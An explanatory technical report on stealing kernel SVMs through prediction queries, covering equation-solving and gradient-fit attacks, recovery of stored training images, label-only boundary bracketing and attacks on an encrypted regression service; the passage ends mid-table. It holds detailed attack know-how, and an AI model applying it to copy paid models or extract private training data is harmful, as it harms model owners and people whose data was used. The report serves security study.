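# Stealing nonlinear kernel SVMs through queries, and how the kernel affects the difficulty

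## Kernel SVMs and what a query reveals

A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that learns from labelled examples to put new inputs into one of two classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. Owners often sell access to such models over the internet. The customer sends an input and gets an answer, while the model stays on the owner's server. Model extraction, or model stealing, is the attempt to build a working copy of the model from those answers alone. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) distinguishes this from breaking into the server and taking the model file. Below, "victim" means the SVM under attack and "copy" means the attacker's model. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) call them "target" and "substitute" in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*.

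The most obvious motive for stealing a model is money. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) reported that Google charged at least $0.50 per 1,000 predictions. At that rate, a million predictions cost $500, while a copy built with 5,000 queries costs $2.50 and can then be used without paying fees. Even the customer who supplied the training data can have a reason to steal the model, because a platform may train it cheaply, refuse to hand it over, and recover the cost through prediction fees that a copy would avoid. *Model Privacy* (2025) adds another possible attacker, a rival who wants to sell the same service.

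A copy also helps someone who wants to evade a filter. Su and Li (2022), in *An Efficient Method for Sample Adversarial Perturbations against Nonlinear Support Vector Machines*, compute the smallest change to an input that flips an SVM's answer. With suitable settings, they flipped the answer for every image in a set of 366 handwritten digits. Their calculation requires the SVM's weights and support vectors, but an attacker who lacks these can run it on a copy and send the altered input to the victim.

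Kernel SVMs also risk exposing their training data, because the formula they compute contains some of the training examples verbatim. If the model was trained on patient records, anyone who recovers the formula obtains some of those records. In *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data*, Barzilai, Margalit and colleagues (2025) reconstructed photographs of faces using only queries to a kernel regression model, a close relative of the SVM.

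### The score and the kernel

For an input x, an SVM first computes a real number, the score:

f(x) = α₁K(x, x₁) + … + αₘK(x, xₘ) + b

The label is the sign of the score, +1 or -1, and the inputs with score zero form the decision boundary. The support vectors x₁ to xₘ are the training examples whose weight αᵢ is non-zero after training. The weight is positive for examples of class +1 and negative for class -1, and b is a constant. *Support Vector Machines with Applications* notes that the support vectors are often a small fraction of the data.

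K is the kernel, a function that turns two inputs into one number. Five kernels matter here:

- linear: K(x, y) = x·y
- quadratic: K(x, y) = (x·y + 1)²
- cubic: K(x, y) = (x·y + 1)³
- hyperbolic tangent: K(x, y) = tanh(a x·y + c), with constants a and c
- Gaussian, or RBF (radial basis function): K(x, y) = exp(-γ‖x - y‖²)

*Deconstructing Kernel Machines* (Ali, Rushdi and Ho, 2014) takes these five as the kernels an attacker should expect to meet. It defines the RBF kernel with a width σ, so that γ = 1/(2σ²), and labels the low side of the boundary +1. The RBF kernel puts a bump around each support vector, and a larger γ makes the bump narrower.

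With the linear kernel the boundary is flat: a straight line if the inputs have two coordinates, a hyperplane if they have more. No straight line separates the inside of a circle from the outside. One remedy is to give the SVM more columns of data. Take an input x = (u, v) and replace it with six numbers:

φ(x) = (u², v², √2uv, √2u, √2v, 1)

A linear SVM can now use these features. Its boundary is flat in the six-dimensional feature space, but in the original plane it can be an ellipse, a parabola or a hyperbola.

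The drawback is that the number of columns grows quickly. With 100 input coordinates the same method needs 5,151 columns, and the cubic version needs 176,851. However, an SVM uses its inputs only through inner products, both in training and in scoring, and expanding the terms shows that φ(x)·φ(y) = (x·y + 1)². The kernel trick is to get the inner product in six dimensions by taking the inner product in two, adding one and squaring, without ever computing φ. *Kernels and Ensembles* (2007) gives the general result that any non-negative definite kernel is an inner product under some φ, which does not need to be known.

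With the RBF kernel, the list φ(x) would be infinitely long, but the model's owner can still compute the score as a finite sum with one term per support vector. The length matters more to an attacker, who can write out φ for a polynomial kernel and treat the victim as a linear SVM with extra columns, but cannot do this for an RBF kernel.

### A victim whose boundary is a circle

A small example will serve for the rest of the report. The victim takes inputs x = (u, v) and uses the quadratic kernel. It has four support vectors at (±√2, 0) and (0, ±√2), each with weight 1/4, a further one at the origin with weight -1, and b = -1. The two support vectors on the horizontal axis contribute

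¼(√2u + 1)² + ¼(-√2u + 1)² = u² + ½

and the two on the vertical axis contribute v² + ½ in the same way. The origin contributes -1 whatever the input, since its inner product with anything is zero. Adding these and b gives

f(x) = u² + v² + 1 - 1 - 1 = ‖x‖² - 1

The boundary is therefore the unit circle, with label +1 outside and -1 inside. An SVM trained to separate the four outer points from the origin with the widest possible margin in feature space can arrive at these weights, because the outer points score exactly +1, the origin scores exactly -1, and the weights sum to zero.

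### What the service sends back

A service may return the label, the score, or a probability fitted to the score. For the circle victim, if the probability is 1/(1 + exp(-f)), three queries would return the following.

| Input | Label | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | +1 | 3 | 0.95 |
| (1.1, 0) | +1 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| (0, 0.5) | -1 | -0.75 | 0.32 |

The attacker learns from the labels that the first two inputs lie on the same side of the boundary, but not how close they are to it. Each score gives an exact equation in the victim's unknown weights and support vectors, and with enough equations the attacker can try to solve for them. With labels alone, the attacker has to search for the boundary, for instance by repeatedly halving the segment between a positive and a negative input, which is called bracketing.

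An SVM does not produce probabilities by itself, so software computes them afterwards from its score f. As scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* describes, this Python library uses a second, smaller model to map the score to a number between 0 and 1. When a user asks one of the library's SVMs for probabilities, scikit-learn applies Platt's method, which is a logistic regression on the score: p = 1/(1 + exp(Af + B)), with A and B fitted to data. An attacker who sees p can easily undo this, because log(p/(1 - p)) = -Af - B gives the score up to two constants. The library's other option, isotonic regression, fits a curve that can have flat stretches, where different scores yield the same probability.

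Tramèr and colleagues reasoned that SVMs give no probabilities, so they tried only retraining attacks on RBF kernel SVMs. In these attacks, the attacker trains a copy on inputs that the victim has labelled. A current system may well return more than labels. *AICCE* (2026), which describes an automated compliance checker, pairs an RBF kernel SVM with probabilities calibrated after training. If a service exposed such probabilities, the 2016 label-only experiments would understate what an attacker could do.

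A query can also return an explanation. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) lists gradient-based explanations, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the answer, alongside labels and probabilities. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) studies services that return a counterfactual, roughly the nearest input that would have received the other label. For the circle victim, the counterfactual of (2, 0) is almost exactly (1, 0), so a single query would yield a boundary point. However, the paper's results cover only linear models.

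### What the attacker knows at the start

The attacks rely on quite different assumptions. In nearly all of them, the attacker knows how many coordinates an input has and the range of each, which a service must document anyway for customers to use it. In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) also assume that the attacker knows the kernel and its parameters, but has no training data and does not know how real inputs are distributed. The attacker can send any input, however unnatural. Ali and colleagues assume only that the kernel is one of the five above, but their attacker also starts with a few inputs of each class.

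Assuming a known kernel is mostly fair, because few kernels are in common use and people choose γ by habit or from a short list. *AICCE* sets γ = 1/d for its SVM, where d is the number of input features after preprocessing, and describes this as a common default. An attacker who can count the features can guess it. Where a guess is not enough, Tramèr and colleagues propose "extract-and-test", in which the attacker builds one copy for each candidate value and keeps the one that best matches the victim on held-out queries. The attacker can reuse the same answers for every candidate, so trying twenty values of γ need not take more queries than trying one.

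Assumptions about preprocessing are less safe, because many services rescale inputs before passing them to the model. With a linear model, this doesn't hinder the attacker, because the copy's weights can absorb the scaling. But the RBF kernel depends on distances, so if the service scales some coordinates more than others, a copy built on the raw inputs will use the wrong distances unless the attacker also recovers the scaling.

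Some attackers also have data. Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish samples from the victim's own distribution, samples from the same problem area, unrelated samples, and no real data at all. They argue that attacks are worth comparing only if they start with the same knowledge. Their comparison covers 47 papers on image classifiers. They found the work on other kinds of model, including kernel SVMs, too scattered to draw overall conclusions from.

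### How to tell whether a copy is good

The usual measure is agreement, which many authors call fidelity: the share of N inputs on which copy and victim give the same label.

agreement = (1/N) · #{i : copy(xᵢ) = victim(xᵢ)}

Accuracy compares the copy's predictions with the true labels rather than with the victim's predictions. A copy can be more accurate than its victim and still agree with it poorly, if it correctly classifies inputs that the victim misclassifies.

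Agreement between the copy and the victim depends heavily on where the inputs come from. Tramèr and colleagues measure it on test data that resemble the training data and on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole permitted range, where 10,000 inputs gave stable estimates. Suppose the circle victim accepts inputs between -2 and 2 in each coordinate, and real inputs cluster near the origin and near radius √2. A copy whose boundary is a circle of radius 1.2 then agrees with the victim on practically all test data but on only 91% of uniform inputs, because the ring between the two circles takes up about 9% of the square.

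Agreement on uniform inputs can also overstate how good a copy is. A worthless copy that answers +1 to every input agrees with the circle victim on 80% of that square. In ten dimensions, with a unit sphere as the boundary and coordinates between -1 and 1, the sphere fills only 0.25% of the cube, so the same copy reaches 99.75% agreement. A figure such as "99% agreement on uniform inputs" therefore means little unless we know what share of the input space each class occupies.

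A stricter standard is to recover the model's parameters. For linear classifiers, the error can be measured as the distance between the true and recovered weight vectors. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cover all of these measures with one definition. Given an error function, a tolerance ε and a budget of q queries, an attack succeeds against a class of models if, for every victim in the class, its final error is at most ε with at least a stated probability. The definition leaves the error function open, and the choice should depend on the attacker's motive. An attacker avoiding fees needs a copy that agrees with the victim on realistic inputs. An attacker trying to evade the model may need only a rough copy. Tramèr and colleagues cite work on deep neural networks in which about 80% agreement was enough for inputs that fooled the copy to also fool the victim with high probability. An attacker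 who wants training data needs the support vectors.

### Same answers, different support vectors

A copy can match the victim's score at every input and still have different support vectors. In the circle example, replacing the victim's four outer support vectors with (1, 1), (1, -1), (-1, 1) and (-1, -1), while keeping the weights at 1/4, leaves the score at ‖x‖² - 1 everywhere. So does replacing them with three points at radius √2, spaced 120° apart, with weight 1/3 each. The support vector at the origin can also be removed if b changes from -1 to -2. Since the score is the same in every case, no query can tell these models apart.

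The reason is that the score depends on the support vectors only through the weighted sum of their six-number feature vectors φ(xᵢ). For this victim the sum is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and many other sets of points give the same sum. Ali and colleagues call the points in these substitute sets "quasi-support vectors". For a polynomial kernel they reproduce the boundary exactly, so they suit an attacker who wants free predictions or evasion, but they need not be anyone's training data.

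An attacker who sees only labels can recover even less. Multiplying the score by a positive constant never changes its sign, so labels can't determine the scale of the weights. For the circle victim, they can't determine the kernel either. An RBF score with one support vector at the origin, weight -1 and b = exp(-γ) is positive exactly when ‖x‖ > 1, so for every value of γ it gives the same label as the victim on every input, using one support vector instead of five.

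With an RBF kernel and exact scores, the freedom disappears. Suppose two RBF models with the same γ give equal scores at every input. The difference between their scores is a weighted sum of bumps at distinct centres, plus a constant, and it is zero everywhere. The bumps approach zero far from all the centres, so the constant must be zero. The RBF kernel is also strictly positive definite, which means that bumps at distinct centres never cancel completely, so every weight in the difference must be zero. The two models therefore have the same support vectors with the same weights. Barzilai and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a broad family of kernels, in models without the constant b, and show that equality at finitely many random queries is enough. Their theorem applies only when the scores match exactly, so it doesn't cover a copy that merely agrees with the victim on 99% of labels.

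## Solving for the model when scores are returned

Each exact score f(z) that the victim model returns for a query z gives the attacker one equation in the model's hidden parameters. Tramèr and colleagues call solving these equations an equation-solving attack. No query depends on an earlier answer, so the attacker can send them all at once. How hard the equations are to solve depends on the kernel.

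### Polynomial kernels

Suppose the attacker knows that the circle victim uses the quadratic kernel, but nothing else about it. With two input coordinates, every score from such a model has the form

f(u, v) = c₁u² + c₂v² + c₃uv + c₄u + c₅v + c₆

The support vectors, their weights and b affect the score only through these six coefficients. The score is nonlinear in u and v, but the attacker chooses their values, so each equation is linear in the coefficients. Six queries give the following.

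| Query | Score | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | -1 | c₆ = -1 |
| (2, 0) | 3 | 4c₁ + 2c₄ + c₆ = 3 |
| (-2, 0) | 3 | 4c₁ - 2c₄ + c₆ = 3 |
| (0, 2) | 3 | 4c₂ + 2c₅ + c₆ = 3 |
| (0, -2) | 3 | 4c₂ - 2c₅ + c₆ = 3 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄ + c₅ + c₆ = 1 |

The second and third equations give c₁ = 1 and c₄ = 0, the next two give c₂ = 1 and c₅ = 0, and the last gives c₃ = 0. The copy is u² + v² - 1, which is exactly the victim's score. A seventh query can test the guess that the kernel is quadratic. The copy predicts a score of 4 at (1, 2), and any other answer would mean the guess is wrong.

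The queries must not all lie on one curve of the same type. If the attacker sent six points on the circle of radius 2, every score would be 3, and a copy that always returns 3 would fit these scores as well as the true model. Randomly chosen points avoid this problem with probability one.

Tramèr and colleagues ran the linear version of this attack in 2016 on logistic regression, a linear model whose probabilities reveal its score. They needed one more query than the number of input coordinates, which came to 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies gave the same label as the victims on every tested input. Attacking a polynomial kernel SVM with a known kernel is the same problem with more columns, so the same method works but needs more queries.

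### RBF kernels

With an RBF kernel, some of the unknowns are inside exponentials:

f(z) = α₁exp(-γ‖z - x₁‖²) + … + αₘexp(-γ‖z - xₘ‖²) + b

The attacker has to find m weights, m support vectors with d coordinates each, b, and possibly γ, for a total of up to m(d + 1) + 2 numbers. This is still easy with a single support vector in one dimension. If γ = 1, b = 0 and the support vector is at x, then f(1)/f(0) = exp(2x - 1), so two scores give x and then its weight. With a second support vector or a nonzero b, taking logarithms no longer separates the unknowns, and the attacker usually fits them numerically.

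The fit starts from a random guess at the support vectors' positions and weights. Its loss is the average squared difference between the copy's scores and the victim's over all the queries. Gradient descent repeatedly changes every number in the copy a little to reduce the loss, often hundreds of thousands of times. Where the copy's score is too low, for instance, this pulls nearby support vectors with positive weight towards the query. The fit runs on the attacker's own computer, so if it fails, the attacker can start again from another random guess without sending any new queries.

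Fits do fail, because gradient descent can stall far from the answer. Suppose the victim has one bump of weight 1 at zero, with γ = 1, and the copy has one bump of weight a at position c. Averaged over evenly spaced queries on a long line, the loss is proportional to

a² + 1 - 2a·exp(-c²/2)

The best values are a = 1 and c = 0. Starting from a = 1 and c = 1, the exponential is 0.61 and descent moves the bump to the right place. Starting from a = 1 and c = 5, the exponential is about 0.000004, and shrinking the bump reduces the loss far more than moving it. Its weight therefore falls almost to zero while it stays near 5, and with so little weight, the gradient that would move it is almost zero too. With many bumps there are also true local minima, where the copy is wrong but every small change makes the fit worse.

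The attacker also has to guess m. Guessing too high does little harm, as Tramèr and colleagues point out, because extra support vectors with weight zero leave the score unchanged, so the true model is still a solution. Several guessed points can also match the same support vector and share its weight. If the guess is too low, the copy generally cannot fit all the scores, and the best fit may place one point between several real support vectors.

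In 2025, Barzilai and colleagues tested guesses that were too high and too low for the number of stored points, using kernel regression models that stored 500 small photographs. They used the Laplace kernel, exp(-γ‖x - y‖), which has a sharp peak where the RBF kernel has a rounded one. They counted a match when a reconstructed image and a training image were each other's nearest neighbours. With the correct guess of 500 points, they matched 406 training images. With 700 points they matched 483, and with 300 points about 250. Extra points probably help because, when some get stuck, others may have started closer to the missing images.

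### Turning a probability back into a score

If p is a probability from Platt's method, log(p/(1 - p)) equals g = -Af - B, where f is the score and A and B are constants. For the circle victim, g equals f, so at (2, 0) both are log(0.9526/0.0474) = 3.00.

The attacker can continue without knowing A and B. Multiplying a quadratic polynomial by a constant and adding a constant gives another quadratic polynomial, so the same six queries recover g. With an RBF kernel, the fitted weights are multiplied by -A and the constant term changes. The support vectors and γ stay the same, so an attacker who only wants training data can stop after the fit.

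To reproduce the labels correctly, the attacker also needs the value of g at the decision boundary. If the service returns +1 whenever p exceeds one half, that value is zero. If it uses the sign of f instead, the value is -B, which lies between the highest g with label -1 and the lowest with label +1. With isotonic regression, the attacker can infer only a range for the score from a probability on a flat stretch of the curve.

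Models with more than two classes often compute a score fᵢ for each class i and turn the scores into probabilities pᵢ with the softmax function, which divides exp(fᵢ) by the sum of the exponentials over all classes. Since log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = fᵢ - fⱼ, the attacker learns the differences between scores but not any constant added to all of them. The differences are enough to predict every probability and label.

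### What exact scores determine

After the six queries to the circle victim, the attacker can learn nothing new from further scores. They still cannot determine the four outer support vectors, because rotating these vectors about the origin leaves all six coefficients unchanged.

This is typical of the quadratic kernel. For example, a victim with 10 input coordinates and 500 support vectors stores 5,501 numbers, including the weights and b, but its score has only 66 coefficients. In *Optimal Reduced-Set Vectors for Support Vector Machines with a Quadratic Kernel*, Thies and Weber use this to speed up SVMs by replacing the support vectors with a smaller set that reproduces the score exactly. They append a constant coordinate to each input, so that (x·y + 1)² becomes the square of an inner product. The score then depends on the support vectors only through one symmetric matrix, the weighted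 sum of x′x′ᵀ over the extended support vectors x′, and many sets of vectors give the same matrix.

A cubic kernel can reveal more about the owner's training data than a quadratic one, because its coefficients form a three-way array instead of a matrix. Leaving b aside, if the extended support vectors are linearly independent, no other set of the same size produces that array. A few hundred photographs with thousands of pixels each easily meet this condition. Barzilai and colleagues matched 26% of 500 training photographs in a kernel regression model with a cubic kernel, so a polynomial kernel does not by itself protect the training data.

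With the RBF kernel, exact scores determine every support vector and weight, because Gaussian bumps at distinct centres are linearly independent. For a model with m support vectors and no constant b, Barzilai and colleagues prove that more than m(d + 1) random queries are enough. The proof counts dimensions:

- A wrong model with m support vectors has m(d + 1) adjustable numbers.
- The inputs where its score happens to equal the victim's form a surface of d - 1 dimensions, so a list of q such inputs has q(d - 1) dimensions.
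- All the lists of q queries that fail to expose some wrong model therefore have at most m(d + 1) + q(d - 1) dimensions, while the set of all possible lists has qd.

Once q exceeds m(d + 1), the first total is smaller than the second, and a random list of q queries rules out every wrong model with probability one. If the attacker guesses that there are more than m support vectors, the guessed number replaces m in the bound.

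The theorem requires a perfect fit, and Barzilai and colleagues leave open how hard it is for gradient descent to get near one.

Very different models can also have almost the same scores. For example, one model might have a bump of weight 1 at zero, and another might have two bumps of weight 1/2 at 0.1 and -0.1. When γ = 100, their scores differ by 0.63 at zero. When γ = 0.01, the bumps are so wide that the scores never differ by more than 0.0001, which a service that rounds to three decimals would usually hide. Very narrow bumps also make the model hard to recover, because most queries land where every bump is practically zero. Barzilai and colleagues saw both effects with the Laplace kernel. They varied γ from 0.01 to 0.3, and their reconstructions got worse towards both ends of the range.

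### Recovering stored digits

Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 that such a fit can expose training examples. They attacked kernel logistic regression models, which compute one weighted sum of kernel values per class and convert the sums into probabilities with softmax. Like an RBF SVM, such a model stores training examples and uses a kernel that peaks at each one. An SVM's training procedure selects its support vectors, but Tramèr and colleagues chose the stored examples themselves. None of the prediction services they surveyed offered kernel logistic regression at the time.

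The data were 1,797 handwritten digits of 64 pixels each, in ten classes. The first victim stored 20 randomly chosen digits. Tramèr and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew this number, and the unknowns were:

- 20 × 64 = 1,280 pixel values
- 20 × 10 = 200 weights, one per stored digit and class
- 10 constants, one per class

The attacker had to solve for 1,490 unknowns. This count excludes γ, so the attacker must have known it. Each query returned ten probabilities, so 5,000 queries gave the attacker 50,000 equations for fitting the copy. Because the ten probabilities sum to one, only 45,000 of these equations are independent, but that is still about thirty times the number of unknowns.

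The fit started from random pixels, with no knowledge of what digits look like. Tramèr and colleagues print five of the stored digits beside the closest extracted images, and the pairs look similar enough to show that individual training examples leaked. We cannot tell from five pairs how many of the 20 the attacker would have recognised without the originals for comparison.

Tramèr and colleagues' second victim model stored all 1,257 training digits, but the attacker guessed that it stored only ten. The copy had 750 unknowns (10 × 64 = 640 pixel values, 100 weights and 10 constants), which they fitted to 10,000 equations from 1,000 queries. The extracted images looked like blurred averages of the training digits in a class, such as an average 3 or an average 7. They found this surprising, but it fits the earlier point about guessing too low. The copy had only one bump for every 126 stored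 digits, and a good place for a bump is near the middle of a class. An average digit reveals much less about the people whose handwriting was in the data than copies of their own digits would.

### Recovering photographs from RBF SVMs

Later work attacked SVMs directly. *No Classifier Left Behind* (Clark, Alten et al., 2020) studied attacks that use an RBF SVM's confidence values to extract its training images. Barzilai and colleagues have since measured how many images such an attack recovers.

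Their method is the gradient fit described above, with real or synthetic images as queries. The attacker doesn't need to know the true labels of these images, so large public collections can be used. Each victim model was trained on 500 images. One set of experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and another used celebrity faces with 40 yes-or-no attributes. The table gives the share of training images with a match and the share that also passed a visual similarity test, which earlier work used to identify high-quality reconstructions.

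| Victim | Images | Matched | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF kernel regression | CIFAR-10 | 67.8% | 62.2% |
| RBF kernel regression | faces | 57.4% | 40.4% |
| RBF SVM | faces | 50.8% | 3.4% |
| Laplace kernel regression | faces | 81.2% | 57.0% |
| Laplace SVM | faces | 25.0% | 1.8% |

For the RBF SVM, 3.4% is 17 faces out of 500. The other matches were mostly poor likenesses, since an image can be the nearest neighbour of another without resembling it much. On CIFAR-10, Barzilai and colleagues saw no clear difference between attacks on SVMs and on kernel regression, so the gap on faces may not hold in general. A plausible reason for the gap is that SVM training gives some examples very small weights, so they hardly affect any score.

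Having too few equations may have limited all the results on faces. A colour image of 64 × 64 pixels has 12,288 coordinates, so 500 images with 40 weights each make about 6.16 million unknowns. The attack used 162,770 queries with 40 scores each, which gave about 6.51 million equations, only 6% more than the unknowns. On CIFAR-10, with about three times as many equations as unknowns, the attack recovered more of the RBF regression model's images.

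A two-class SVM returns only one score per query, so the theorem requires just over 1.5 million queries for 500 stored CIFAR-10 images. These would cost about $770 at Google's 2016 price of $0.50 per 1,000. The computation is also manageable, since a run with 500,000 queries and 300,000 steps took about 11 hours on one graphics processor. Barzilai and colleagues report that far fewer queries and steps still gave decent results.

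An attacker who knows what kind of images to expect can use fewer queries by searching a smaller space. Barzilai and colleagues used principal component analysis to describe each image with fewer numbers, keeping only the directions in which natural images vary most. The number of queries needed fell roughly in proportion to the number of coordinates, with about the same reconstruction quality. They also tried restricting the search to images that a pretrained image generator could produce. For RBF kernel regression on faces, this raised the share of high-quality reconstructions to 58.6%, at twice the resolution.

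Keeping the parameters secret gave the owner little protection in these experiments. Barzilai and colleagues adapted an earlier attack that reads the model's parameters and ran it on the same CIFAR-10 images. It matched 46.2% of the training set, while their own attack, which uses only queries, matched 67.8%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older attack, which cannot handle an infinite feature space and had to use a 400,000-feature approximation of the RBF kernel.

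All these attacks can recover only the examples that the model stores, which are its support vectors. In an SVM with few support vectors, most training examples have weight zero and leave no bump to find. Support vectors lie close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it, so in a medical SVM the examples at risk would be the borderline and misclassified patients.

### Copying a regression service through encryption

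Some services cannot withhold the score because it is the output they sell. Support vector regression (SVR) predicts a number, such as a distance or a price, instead of a class. MathWorks gives the prediction as a weighted sum over the support vectors plus a constant, which is the same form as an SVM classifier's score before its sign is taken.

Reith, Schneider and Tkachenko (2019) attacked both SVMs and SVR models in *Efficiently Stealing your Machine Learning Models*. *Approximating Black-Box Deep Neural Networks using Active Learning* (Schmidl, 2021) describes their method for each kernel. For linear and quadratic SVR, they solve equations whose unknowns are the weights in feature space. However, the attacker can send only ordinary inputs, and not every combination of feature values corresponds to one. Reith and colleagues therefore start from an input of all zeros and fill in coordinates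 step by step, much as the six queries to the circle victim did.

The attack on the RBF kernel used retraining instead of solving for the support vectors. It chose new queries where the current copy was least certain. An attacker who doesn't know the kernel trains one copy for each candidate kernel. Across four datasets, Schmidl reports 99% accuracy for equation solving on linear, quadratic and other polynomial SVR models. Retraining also extracted the RBF models but was significantly slower.

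Their most striking target was a fully encrypted service that finds a phone's position inside a building, designed by Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2016) in *Privacy-Preserving Wi-Fi Fingerprinting Indoor Localization*. The phone measures Wi-Fi signals, and the server holds a model that turns these measurements into a position. The design is meant to hide the phone's measurements and location from the server, and the server's information about the area from the phone. It supports Gaussian RBF and sigmoid kernels and uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate with numbers it cannot read.

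Reith and colleagues extracted what they call a highly accurate copy of this model with 854 queries. They estimated the attack would take 7 minutes over the internet and the queries would cost about $0.09 on Amazon's machine learning platform, or roughly $0.10 per 1,000. Their equation-solving attack does not cover the RBF and sigmoid kernels of this design, so the copy probably came from retraining. Retraining would help explain why so few queries were enough, since a copy can predict positions well without containing the victim's support vectors.

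The attack did not rely on a flaw in the encryption. *SONNI* (Sperling and Kulkarni) describes the usual arrangement, in which the client encrypts its input, the server computes on the encrypted data, and the client decrypts the result. An attacker who is a client of the encrypted circle victim would encrypt (2, 0) and decrypt the answer to get 3. Five more queries would complete the same table as before and yield the same six coefficients.

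Even a perfectly secure protocol would not prevent these attacks. Cryptographers call a protocol secure if it reveals no more than an imaginary trusted party would by taking the client's input and the server's model and returning only f(x) to the client. The attacks need only inputs and their scores, so they would work against the trusted party too. Encrypting the queries can even leave the model's owner worse off, because the server can no longer check them for unusual inputs, although it can still count them and charge for each one.

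## Extracting polynomial kernels from labels alone

When a service returns only labels, a query gives the attacker an equation only if the input lies on the decision boundary, where the score must be zero. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, used boundary points to recover linear classifiers, and a modified version of their method works for polynomial kernels.

### Line search on a linear classifier

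Lowd and Meek assume that the attacker can query any input and starts with one positive and one negative example. A linear classifier outputs +1 when w·x exceeds a threshold, and the attacker wants to find the weights w. Suppose the hidden weights are (2, 1), the threshold is 3, and the attacker starts with (2, 2), labelled +1, and (0, 0), labelled -1.

1. The attacker turns the positive input into the negative one, one coordinate at a time, until the label flips. Here it flips at the first change, from (2, 2) to (0, 2), so u has a positive weight. Labels can't reveal the scale of the weights, so the attacker sets this one to 1.
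2. A binary search between (2, 2) and (0, 2) finds the boundary at (0.5, 2).
3. The attacker lowers u by 1, which gives (-0.5, 2). In the new scale, the score there is exactly 1 too low for a positive label.
4. From this input the attacker raises v until the label flips, which happens at v = 4. Raising v by 2 made up for lowering u by 1, so v has weight 1/2.

The recovered weights are (1, 1/2), which have the same ratio as (2, 1), and the boundary point from step 2 then gives the threshold. With more coordinates, the attacker repeats step 4 for each one. Lowd and Meek prove that this finds every weight to within a factor of 1 + ε, and the number of queries per coordinate grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

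Tramèr and colleagues ran the attack in 2016 on logistic regression models that returned only labels. It needed about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most, roughly 50 times as many as an attack that solves equations using probabilities.

The attack also needs coordinates that can vary continuously. If each coordinate is yes or no, such as whether an email contains a certain word, there is no line to search along. Lowd and Meek prove that for such inputs even deciding whether a given coordinate can ever change the label is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. In their experiments on spam filters, they therefore looked for small changes that would disguise a message rather than trying to recover the weights.

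### Bracketing a boundary point

The binary search in step 2 is a bracketing method, and it works for nonlinear classifiers too. An SVM's score changes continuously with the input, so any segment from a positive to a negative input must cross the boundary. The attacker queries the segment's midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats until the remaining piece is shorter than a chosen precision ε. The attacker then uses the midpoint of that piece as the boundary point.

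For the circle victim, bracketing from (0, 0) to (1.5, 0) begins with these values of u:

| Query | Label | Remaining segment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | -1 | 0.75 to 1.5 |
| 1.125 | +1 | 0.75 to 1.125 |
| 0.9375 | -1 | 0.9375 to 1.125 |
| 1.03125 | +1 | 0.9375 to 1.03125 |

If all inputs come from a region of diameter K, Ali and colleagues give the cost of one boundary point as at most

log₂(K/ε) + 1

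queries. With K = 4 and ε = 10⁻⁶, this is 22.9, or about 23. The number of input coordinates doesn't appear in the formula, and each further decimal place of precision costs only three or four queries.

The formula leaves out the queries needed to find two inputs with different labels. The circle fills 20% of the square that the victim accepts, so an attacker who queries at random needs about five queries on average to find a point inside the circle. For the ten-dimensional sphere that fills 0.25% of its cube, the average is about 400. An attacker who already has a real example of each class doesn't need these queries.

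### The trouble with searching in feature space

Tramèr and colleagues proposed a simple extension of Lowd and Meek's attack to polynomial kernels. An SVM with such a kernel is linear in the features φ(x), so the attacker could run the attack on those features and recover the weight vector α₁φ(x₁) + … + αₘφ(xₘ). The extension requires that φ and its inverse be feasible to compute, which rules out the RBF kernel. Tramèr and colleagues did not include a polynomial kernel in their label-only experiments.

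Chandrasekaran and colleagues pointed out a gap in this proposal. The attacker can send only inputs x, so a query chosen in feature space is useful only if some x has exactly those features, and most points in feature space have no such x. Suppose the attacker tries to bracket the boundary between the circle victim's φ(0, 0) and φ(2, 0). The midpoint is (2, 0, 0, √2, 0, 1). Its first entry is u² and its fourth is √2u, so an input with these features would need both u² = 2 and u = 1, which is impossible. The search therefore fails at its first step. Lowd and Meek's line search has the same problem, because it changes one feature while holding the rest fixed, and u² cannot change without √2u changing too.

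The restriction can also make the problem harder in principle. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) compares two ways of learning a straight boundary in the plane. A learner who may query any point needs a number of queries proportional to log(1/ε), where ε is now the share of inputs that the copy may get wrong. If the learner may query only points from a given pool, the number can grow in proportion to 1/ε, and the paper's hard case places the pool on a convex curve. A quadratic kernel with one input coordinate creates this situation because the features (x², √2x) of all possible inputs lie on a parabola.

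Suppose a victim accepts numbers from 0 to 1 and answers -1 only between 0.700 and 0.701. Every query outside that interval returns +1, so finding it can take about 1,000 evenly spaced queries. After one negative answer, the attacker can find both ends of the interval by bracketing, with a few dozen more queries. Ben-Eliezer, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Polynomial Threshold Functions*, likewise note that in the worst case, choosing queries cleverly gives no real advantage, even for quadratics in one variable. They also show that the worst case is not typical, since the number of queries again grows only logarithmically if the places where the label changes are spread at random over the range. In the example above, an attacker who never finds the interval still has a copy that agrees with the victim on 99.9% of uniformly drawn inputs.

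### Solving for the circle

The attacker can avoid this problem by searching for the boundary in input space, where every point is a valid query. They repeatedly narrow the gap between two ordinary inputs with different labels to find each boundary point, then compute the features of these points and solve for the weights.

For the circle victim, the unknowns are again c₁ to c₅, the coefficients of u², v², uv, u and v, and the constant c₆. Each boundary point gives an equation with zero on the right-hand side. Such equations can determine the coefficients only up to a common factor, so five independent ones are enough. Suppose the attacker brackets from the origin towards (1.5, 0), (-1.5, 0), (0, 1.5), (0, -1.5) and (1.5, 2). Ignoring the small bracketing errors, this gives:

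| Boundary point | Equation |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | c₁ + c₄ + c₆ = 0 |
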